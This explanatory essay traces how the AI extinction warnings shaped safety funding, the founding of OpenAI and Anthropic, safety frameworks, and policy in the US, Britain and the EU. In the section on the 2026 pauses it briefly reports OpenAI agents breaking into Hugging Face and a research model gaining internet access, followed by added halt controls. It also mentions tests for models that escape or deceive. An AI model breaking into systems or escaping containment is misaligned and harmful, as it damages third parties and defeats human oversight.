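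Musk was funding his own cause, so his gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not show that his warning persuaded anyone else. Open Philanthropy's decision to add $1,186,000 is a better test. Its staff had read the applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded Anthropic, and found more good proposals than FLI could afford. Musk had capped the first round at $6 million and required FLI to spend it evenly over three years, which made it hard to use the whole budget if any project was shorter. Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that FLI would otherwise have funded the additional projects, though some might have found money elsewhere. The gift therefore attracted a second donor, and its terms affected which projects that donor paid for.

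FLI told the programme's finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to be funded, and some strong teams withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were one reason so few winners worked on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models.

### The larger donors

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Many effective altruists took Bostrom's argument seriously and noticed that hardly anyone was working on the problem, so a modest donation might achieve a lot.

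In March 2015, two months after Musk's gift, Open Philanthropy named AI risk as a priority. The gift could have influenced that decision, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, already knew the subject and had published a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's arguments in 2012. Musk may still have made AI risk easier to discuss with donors and academics.

From 2017 to 2024 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave about $336 million to AI safety, or 12% of its total giving, according to Longterm Wiki. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. One $160 million grant, to a new research organisation called Resolution, is over twenty times the size of the whole 2015 round.

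The funder's head of AI grantmaking attributes the increase to experts now expecting very powerful AI sooner, rapid progress in the models (especially at writing software), AI companies' revenue, and a wave of new donors that the field should prepare for. Most of these reasons are events rather than narratives. Executives' forecasts may have contributed to the experts' change of mind, but anyone who used the models in 2026 could see the progress for themselves.

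Other funders are growing too, as estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) show:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
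| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, including some double counting because funders give to one another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because Manifund counts a second fund. The least certain entry is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. Public funding is much smaller, even in Britain, where the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a £27 million fund for research on making AI follow human intentions.

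All of this funding is still less than 2% of the $109 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2024. It also increasingly depends on the AI companies themselves. *AI safety philanthropic capital* models future donations with only two sources of new money, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. If the model is right, AI safety research will have the most money when investors are most enthusiastic about AI.

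That could make funders reluctant to back work that threatens the companies. As a precaution, Astralis refuses money from large AI companies and their employees, and Coefficient by default donates its shares in AI start-ups to a malaria charity. Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, yet through the Survival and Flourishing Fund he supports efforts to impose speed limits and off-switches on AI, which one would not expect from commercial interest alone.

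### Safety's share of research

Safety research has grown along with its funding. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. At ICLR and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, it reached 8.3% in 2026. The number of people working full-time on AI safety, including policy, grew from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

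The timing does not fit Musk's warnings well, because safety's share was still tiny six years later. It rose fastest after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when researchers could study capable language models directly and companies needed to stop them from producing dangerous answers. The extinction warnings of 2023 came in the same period, so it is impossible to separate the two influences by date. Donors don't explain most of the growth either. Only about one in six safety papers at ICLR and ICML in 2026 had an identified link to a safety organisation or funder, though such links are easy to miss.

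Silva objects that the rise of safety research has drawn attention away from people AI already harms. Only 11% of the safety papers mention direct harms to society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. The definitions partly explain this gap, because a paper about discrimination would usually count as ethics. The counts cannot show whether safety took money or researchers away from ethics, but they do show that the new research follows the warnings' emphasis on catastrophe.

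### "Someone other than Google"

OpenAI is the best-documented case of a warning that led to the founding of a company. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he told Musk three months later that he thought no one could stop its development, so "someone other than Google" should build it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a non-profit, with start-up-like pay for the staff if it worked.

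Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, because he believed its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world". The founders wrote these messages privately, some of them before they had a company to advertise, so their fear of Google was more than publicity. They worried mostly about who would control the technology, though Altman also wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement".

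The same emails show that the public story was useful for recruiting. Days before the launch in December 2015, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. He had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, but Fortune (2024) reported that he gave less than $45 million and other donors a little over $90 million. When DeepMind prepared large counteroffers, Altman raised his recruits' pay, though he wrote that they were unimpressed by DeepMind because it did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

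Ilya Sutskever, the research chief, explained in January 2016 that "open" meant sharing the benefits of AI and that it would be fine to stop sharing the science later. He said publishing everything was a good short-term strategy "for recruitment purposes". Altman had planned something similar for a public letter on regulation. He would wait until the laboratory was under way, then release the letter as the thoughts of someone now working on the problem. Because the letter was meant to come out after the company had started, it was unlikely to have been a cause of the company's founding.

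Money became more important to the founders when they calculated what it would take to keep up. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that AGI would need less than $10 billion in hardware. That month Musk forwarded an article about China's new AI plan, calling it perhaps "another reason to change course". Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed and outlined a path from non-profit to for-profit to government project. The founders had discussed a change of structure the week before, so China's plan was an extra argument for something they already wanted.

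The negotiations collapsed over control, as Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control of the company. Brockman and Sutskever objected that a project meant to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" should not let him become the dictator. Altman later testified that when Musk was asked what would happen to his control if he died, he suggested passing it to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Brockman and Sutskever also admitted letting the prospect of financial returns drive their decisions. Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" in private notes that Fortune (2026) quoted from a court order.

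Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, after arguing that it could hope to rival Google only by attaching itself to Tesla. He later sued, saying that the others had betrayed the non-profit's mission. OpenAI replied that he had quoted Brockman's notes out of context and had borrowed its researchers in 2017 to help fix Tesla's self-driving software. A jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

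Commercial interest therefore explains much of what OpenAI became, but it explains the company's founding less well. Founders who cared only about profit would probably have discussed products and customers in 2015, but the emails are mostly about researchers, governance and Google. Ambition and fear of a rival also reinforced each other. Once the founders decided they had to match Google, they needed more money than donors were likely to provide.

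### Anthropic's argument

At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. They argued, much as Altman had, that if somebody is going to build powerful AI anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less. The company's March 2023 essay "Core Views on AI Safety" added a scientific reason: some dangers appear only in the largest models, so researchers without access to those models cannot study these dangers. A successful company could also set an example for its rivals and advise governments from experience.

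The argument assumes that Anthropic's caution changes what other developers do, and that its research does more good than its presence does harm by speeding them up. Both assumptions are hard to check. Critics think that another well-funded competitor makes everyone hurry, whatever its founders intend. Anthropic's supporters reply that Google and OpenAI were already racing, so one more company hardly changed the pace but had some effect on standards.

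Anthropic's early conduct gives evidence for both sides. It finished training the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023, after ChatGPT. Anthropic explained that it had preferred to use the model for safety research and did not want to hasten progress. By waiting, it gave up a chance to be first. But in April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic sought up to $5 billion and told investors that the makers of the best models of 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for others to catch. Anthropic would have needed that money whether it was acting on its founding argument or simply wanted to win.

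Many of Anthropic's first backers had also funded safety research. Jaan Tallinn led its first investment round, which Dustin Moskovitz joined. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist whose exchange collapsed in fraud in November 2022, was the largest investor in the next round. Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 in return for a seat on its board. People persuaded by the warnings therefore funded frontier labs as well as research on the dangers of AI.

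### Twenty per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years to a new Superalignment team. The team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to find out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The promise was unusually specific, as most public statements about responsibility contain nothing an outsider could measure.

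Even so, the pledge was smaller than it first sounded, because the words "to date" fixed it at 20% of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that capacity then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also never said publicly whether the team would receive its share evenly over time or mostly towards the end.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for processors and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. Leike made his complaint under his own name and the other sources were consistent with it, though departing staff may have had grievances.

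The pledge had some effect. The team published research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, gave $10 million in grants to outside researchers. But no contract or regulator guaranteed the team its processors, and product teams were competing for the same machines. After the team's leaders resigned, OpenAI received some bad publicity but kept growing.

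### Safety frameworks

A safety framework, a company's published policy tying safeguards to what its models can do, is a more durable promise. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, with advice from ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests models and is now called METR. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and tests new models for it at set intervals. If a model has the ability, or comes close, the company must add protections against theft and misuse before going further. Anthropic originally promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready.

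OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, shortly before sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks. At least a dozen had done so by the end of 2025. The frameworks closely resemble one another and take most of their content from the warnings of catastrophe. According to Silva, they concentrate on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most contain no threshold for discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do.

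At least once, a safety framework has led a company to take an inconvenient precaution. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic did not have to delay the release for long, though, and a long delay would have been a harder test of the framework.

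The companies also write the rules themselves and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. The change fits its founding argument that a careful company must stay at the frontier, because a company that stopped while others continued would fall behind. But the original promise was valuable because it applied whatever the others did, and Anthropic dropped it as its models were approaching the abilities the policy was written to address.

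The main penalty for Anthropic was damage to its reputation. That November, Nobel and Turing prize winners signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). The organisers cited the abandoned commitments. They could embarrass the company because it had made those commitments publicly, but they had no power to restore them.

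### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI was the company that paused training, although it had made no comparable promise to stop alone. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models. After the changes OpenAI made following that pause, frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt (OpenAI, 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*).

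Incidents explain these pauses better than public warnings do. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in an attack that lasted several days. The September pause followed another incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access. Dario Amodei published an essay that month calling for slower development, but OpenAI had already paused once in August, and its executives had warned about loss of control for years without stopping work.

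The warnings may still have mattered indirectly. Engineers who expect a model to escape are more likely to look for signs of it, and a company that has discussed the danger in public would find it hard to ignore a real case. An internal record of the decision could show whether anyone made that argument. For now, the dates suggest that the incidents, more than the warnings, led to the pauses. The pauses were also short. A company that expected to repair its systems in less than two weeks was giving up much less than Anthropic had once promised to.

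### The promise that came with the warning

A machine that could end human life would also be extraordinarily powerful, and that prospect attracted investors. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that, while raising money, he and Sutskever had found they could persuade reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. He said those people had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". By March Altman was designing a way for large companies to invest with their returns capped at 50 times what they put in. OpenAI created its for-profit arm the next year, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

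Belsunces Gonçalves argues that investors who talk about reducing existential risk can present an extreme gamble as a moral duty. Sutskever's next company is a good example of how well such talk can attract investors. In June 2024 he and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to build nothing else until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion within three months, and by April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion. It had no product or revenue to explain that valuation. Sutskever's reputation as a scientist could explain much of it, but investors were still paying for a future he had described.

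Musk also went from warning about AI to competing to build it. Legum (2026) notes in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* that he founded xAI in 2023. He registered the company in March, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Musk could argue, as Altman had in 2015, that someone more trustworthy than the leaders should be in the race.

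Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has promised superintelligence without ever accepting the warnings about AI's dangers. In 2016 he called Musk's fears "hysterical" and advised developers to "choose hope over fear". In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta offered some researchers at OpenAI and other rivals packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. In July Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would give it to everyone as a personal assistant.

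Six months earlier Altman had announced that OpenAI was turning towards superintelligence, so Zuckerberg, who hired staff from OpenAI, may have taken the goal from there too. But Meta also had to hurry because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users and its own Llama 4 models had disappointed developers that April. A company in that position would have spent heavily however its rivals described their goal. OpenAI's products made the spending seem urgent, and the talk of superintelligence gave Zuckerberg a purpose for it that he could present to researchers and shareholders.

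### Verdicts

Musk's warnings drew attention to safety research, and his gift paid for the field's first large academic grant competition. The gift also led Open Philanthropy to make its first contribution to that competition, though it was already interested in the subject. Most of the money since then has come from donors who got their arguments from Bostrom and effective altruism. The 2026 surge in funding is due more to AI's progress and the fortunes it has created than to any industry leader's speech.

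The warnings shaped the labs' strategy. They helped give OpenAI its original non-profit form and Anthropic its purpose, and they determined which dangers the labs' safety frameworks cover. The labs also used them to justify joining the AI race, raising money and hiring. When a promise became hard to keep, as with the 20% of compute and the unilateral pause, the company failed to deliver it or withdrew it. When OpenAI did stop training, it was responding mainly to what its own models had done.

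## What did the extinction warnings of 2023 change in Washington, London and Brussels?

In the spring of 2023, scientists, campaigners and the heads of AI companies took their warnings to governments in three prominent statements within ten weeks. At the time, the US Congress was not close to passing an AI law, the British government was about to announce that it did not need one, and the European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021. Politicians in all three places heard the same warnings, so differences in what followed should mostly reflect what each government already wanted.

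### Three messages in ten weeks

On 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, in a way that was public and verifiable. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to a pause quickly. No government did so. The letter does not mention extinction by name, though it asks whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also made longer-term demands, including new regulators for AI, tracking of the most capable systems and of large stocks of computing power, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

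On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 by 5 May. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI, signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. The early signatures are unreliable because the text leaked before its planned release and some people maliciously added false names, the institute explained on 31 March (Future of Life Institute, 2023).

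Researchers who study the harms that AI already causes were among the letter's sharpest critics. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that they objected to the letter giving speculative risks too much attention. It adds that talk of existential risk has commercial value for AI companies, which makes such talk harder to read as a simple warning.

Sam Altman brought a more specific proposal to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. He listed three measures, according to the hearing record in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023). A new agency would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. The government would set safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape. Independent auditors would check whether the model met the standards.

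Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law could define the models it covered. Altman said the easiest way would be a threshold of computing power, which would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He did not want to slow down small companies, researchers or open-source developers. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for systems approaching AGI and that existing models did not need it, so his scheme would not have covered the product OpenAI was selling.

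The third message was a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 people signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop deep learning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader of Meta signed. The statement recommended no policy, which made it easy to sign and easy for officials to cite in support of whatever policy they were pursuing.

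### What the senators heard

Senator Richard Blumenthal, chairing the May hearing, read out Altman's 2015 warning about the threat to humanity's existence and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman replied at length, and optimistically, about employment. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not about jobs and that he had not said what it was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", still without mentioning extinction.

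The senators had their own reasons for wanting to regulate AI. Blumenthal, Dick Durbin, Chris Coons and Lindsey Graham all said Congress had failed to control social media and must not repeat the mistake. Several senators had also tried chatbots. Blumenthal opened the hearing with a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Amy Klobuchar said ChatGPT had directed imaginary voters to a made-up polling address, and Marsha Blackburn had asked for a song in the style of Garth Brooks. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

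Altman also relied on the product itself, demonstrating ChatGPT to members of Congress at the Capitol before the hearing. The Oxford Political Review essay quotes a report that many of them reacted as if to a magic show. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) observed that public debate had "advanced dramatically" since ChatGPT's launch.

Altman's willingness to accept regulation impressed senators. Durbin said he could not remember large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Graham compared AI to nuclear power stations, which need a licence, and asked whether a new agency should license AI. Altman said he would be enthusiastic about that. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies, and Graham could not understand why. After the hearing, the law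 firm Pillsbury named Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of an AI agency.

Senator John Kennedy's request for rules to implement is weaker evidence of Altman's influence than it first appears. According to the transcript, Kennedy asked all three witnesses, and Montgomery answered first. The idea of a new technology regulator also predated Altman's testimony. Senator Michael Bennet had introduced a bill in May 2022 to create one for digital platforms.

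### A licence that never became law

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced an outline for an AI law on 8 September, according to Inside Privacy (2023). The text from Blumenthal's office would require developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test its models before release, control its data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants.

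The licence, the agency and the audits all match what Altman proposed in May. Private contact could explain the match just as well as the testimony. At the hearing, Blumenthal thanked OpenAI and IBM for meeting senators "privately in helping to guide what we're going to do". Others also proposed licences. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines, and the executive director of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, suggested to a House committee in June that a new agency might license AI software.

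Altman's testimony probably helped make licensing respectable, but the senators then designed a version that was tougher than his in several respects. They named GPT-4, which his scheme would have exempted. They covered facial recognition and other high-risk uses, which is closer to IBM's approach, and they wanted to let people sue AI companies for harm. They also asked for strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent the industry from capturing the new regulator. A company writing its own regulation would be unlikely to include all of this.

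Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, lists the outline as never enacted. Senator Schumer's roadmap of May 2024 did not recommend a licensing agency. Open-source developers and investors argued that licences would protect the largest companies from competition. Altman also lost interest in licensing, and by May 2025 he was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025).

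In September 2025 the idea's sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, included part of it in a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them. That bill has not become law either.

### Promises first, then an order

The White House moved faster than Congress because it did not need a vote. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google on 4 May, before Altman's testimony and the extinction statement. On 21 July President Biden announced voluntary commitments from those four companies and Amazon, Meta and Inflection. All seven promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, protect the models from theft, share information about risks, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and publish what their systems could and could not do.

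Most of these promises required little of the companies. Altman had already told the Senate that OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 and hired outside experts to attack it. The main promises applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, and a company that broke them faced no legal penalty. Meta joined although its leaders had not signed the extinction statement, which suggests that a company did not have to believe the warning to make the promises.

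Biden followed with Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. It gave agencies tasks on civil rights, workers, immigration, privacy and much else. Its strictest provision used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report to the government the training of any model that used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), along with how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

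Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models, in about twelve days. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the best-known model of the day, took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of that threshold. The order therefore put no immediate burden on the models that companies were already selling.

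This part of the order resembles the warnings more closely than anything else Washington did in 2023. The pause letter called on governments to track both capable systems and large stocks of computing power, and the order covered both. Altman had described a compute threshold to Ossoff. The order also defined the models of concern by their potential to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Two of Altman's examples, biological agents and escape, are close to items on that list.

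However, neither Altman nor the letter had specified a number, and specialists had been discussing compute thresholds independently. In July 2023, researchers from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a paper on regulating frontier models that considered training compute as a way to identify them. The drafters of the order could have taken the design from that literature rather than from any chief executive. Some of the literature came from the companies' staff, so the industry may have contributed to the design more through its researchers than through its leaders' speeches.

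Officials mainly cited influences other than the extinction warnings. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard what voice cloning could do. Reed said Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and that it added to his worries. When he signed the executive order, Biden joked about a fake video of himself. Reed may have told the story partly because it would appeal to the press, but it is consistent with the order, which gives more space to fraud and discrimination than to catastrophe.

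Harris openly resisted the emphasis on extinction. In a speech in London two days after the signing, she asked whether it was not existential for a pensioner to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. She wanted governments to deal with "the full spectrum" of risks. The White House had been working on discrimination and privacy before ChatGPT was released, and had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. The warnings seem to have added a section on frontier models to a programme Biden's officials already had.

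President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed but not finalized a rule requiring regular reports from developers. California still used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations to define frontier models in a law it passed later that year.

### London changes a taskforce's purpose

Britain's response appears to be the clearest success for the warnings, although the order of events makes their influence less certain. The government had promised light regulation in March, but in November it hosted the world's first AI safety summit. It also turned a taskforce with £100 million into a public body for testing dangerous models.

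| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | A defence and foreign policy paper announces a taskforce on foundation models |
| 22 March | Date of the pause letter, which reaches the press a week later |
| 29 March | A white paper leaves AI to existing regulators |
| 24 April | Ministers give the taskforce an initial £100 million |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
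| 30 May | Extinction statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth becomes the taskforce's chair |
| 7 September | Ministers rename it the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit, where Sunak launches the AI Safety Institute as the taskforce's successor |

The warnings cannot have created the taskforce. RUSI's *How Refreshing?*, an analysis by a defence think tank, dates the March policy paper to nine days before the date on the pause letter. The idea was older still. According to the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), this committee of outside advisers had urged ministers in December 2022 to build national capability in large language models. The council feared that a few foreign companies would own all foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks.

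Ministers announced the £100 million a month before Sunak met the chief executives, so it did not come out of that meeting either. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes a project for economic growth. The money was to pay for computing infrastructure and for AI in public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" capability and cited research that AI could triple productivity growth. They also mentioned safety many times and hoped that Britain would become "a global standard bearer for AI safety", but they wanted safe models mainly so that businesses and the public would trust and use them.

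That announcement came a month after the pause letter but shows little sign of its influence. The change began in the following six weeks. On 24 May, Sunak and the three chief executives issued a joint statement on risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to LBC's *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears*. A week later, after the extinction statement, Sunak said publicly that the reports would worry people and that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. He announced the summit on 7 June.

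Hogarth's appointment as chair of the taskforce was another sign of the change. He was an investor in AI companies, including Anthropic, and in April he had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". The UK government linked his appointment to the coming summit. By September the taskforce had Bengio on its advisory board and was recruiting researchers to look for dangerous abilities in the most advanced models. That autumn the government gave the job of promoting AI in public services to a new, separate unit, the Incubator for AI.

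The AI Council had already recommended that Britain test foundation models before deployment, so the warnings supplied only part of the design. The council's members were concerned about models that make things up, reproduce bias or weaken security. Marc Warner, chief executive of Faculty, a company that sells AI services to government, contributed to the briefing and welcomed the £100 million in the official announcement. If commercial interest influenced the taskforce, it probably did so at first, when the taskforce's role was to buy and promote AI. After June, the testers focused mainly on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the dangers named in the warnings.

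The chief executives may not have been the decisive influence. Hinton left Google on 1 May to talk freely about AI's dangers, and his interviews received enormous coverage in Britain, where he was born. Sunak also had political reasons to want a summit. Britain had left the EU and had no part in writing the AI Act, but it could lead on safety without passing a law. The meeting of 24 May is still the best evidence that the executives had a direct effect, because the government began using the phrase "existential threats" in a statement it wrote with the three companies.

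At Bletchley Park on 1 November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Oxford Political Review essay criticises officials and journalists for paying attention almost exclusively to the chief executives, although academics and campaigners also attended. Sunak ended the summit by interviewing Musk.

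Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech on 26 October 2023, long after the date, place and purpose of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park had been settled. In the same speech he said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Several companies agreed at the summit to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the big labs had not yet done so. Britain's AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI later that year. The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models but introduced no such bill in its first year in government.

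### Brussels already had a law in progress

The European Commission's proposed AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, put strict conditions on others, such as recruitment, and left most alone. The scheme had no obvious place for a model with many uses, from writing job adverts to writing computer viruses. National governments began adding provisions on general-purpose AI in late 2021 and included them in their joint position of 6 December 2022. ChatGPT came out only six days before that position, too late to be the reason for the provisions. The Future of Life Institute had been asking for such rules since 2021, which shows that campaigners were influencing the text well before their famous letter.

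The European Parliament was still negotiating its own position when the letter appeared. On 17 April, twelve of its members, including the two who led the work on the Act, published a reply. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, to call a global summit. They were already drafting rules for foundation models, which the relevant committees approved on 11 May, before Altman spoke in Washington.

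The full European Parliament adopted its amendments to the AI Act on 14 June by 499 votes to 28. They would require developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to summarise the copyrighted material in their training data. The text had no compute threshold and did not single out extinction. Altman publicly welcomed regulation in general while OpenAI privately lobbied to weaken parts of the Act.

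On 13 September von der Leyen (2023) quoted the extinction statement in full in her annual address to the Parliament to introduce the "very real threats" of AI. She then traced the Act to the political guidelines with which she had taken office in 2019. The Act was more than two years old by then, so she was using the warning to justify a measure it had not caused. She also proposed a scientific panel on AI like the one that assesses climate change. She asked companies to follow the Act's principles voluntarily before it came into force, and cited the American commitments of July as a model.

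In October the negotiators agreed in principle to put heavier duties on the most capable models. The warnings may have encouraged this, since the pause letter and Altman's testimony were both about the most powerful systems. But the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 had already given very large online platforms extra duties to assess "systemic risks". The negotiators reused that phrase for AI, which suggests that the design came more from the EU's own law than from the warnings.

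### Mistral's campaign

Opposition to the heavier duties nearly prevented the deal. Mistral, a French company founded that spring by three researchers from DeepMind and Meta, was building models to compete with OpenAI's and releasing some of them for anyone to use. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared foundation models to programming languages and argued that the law should regulate the products people build with them, as the Commission had originally intended. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, warned that the rules could kill the company. He had also helped organise an open letter in June in which more than 150 executives, from companies such as Siemens and Airbus, said the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness.

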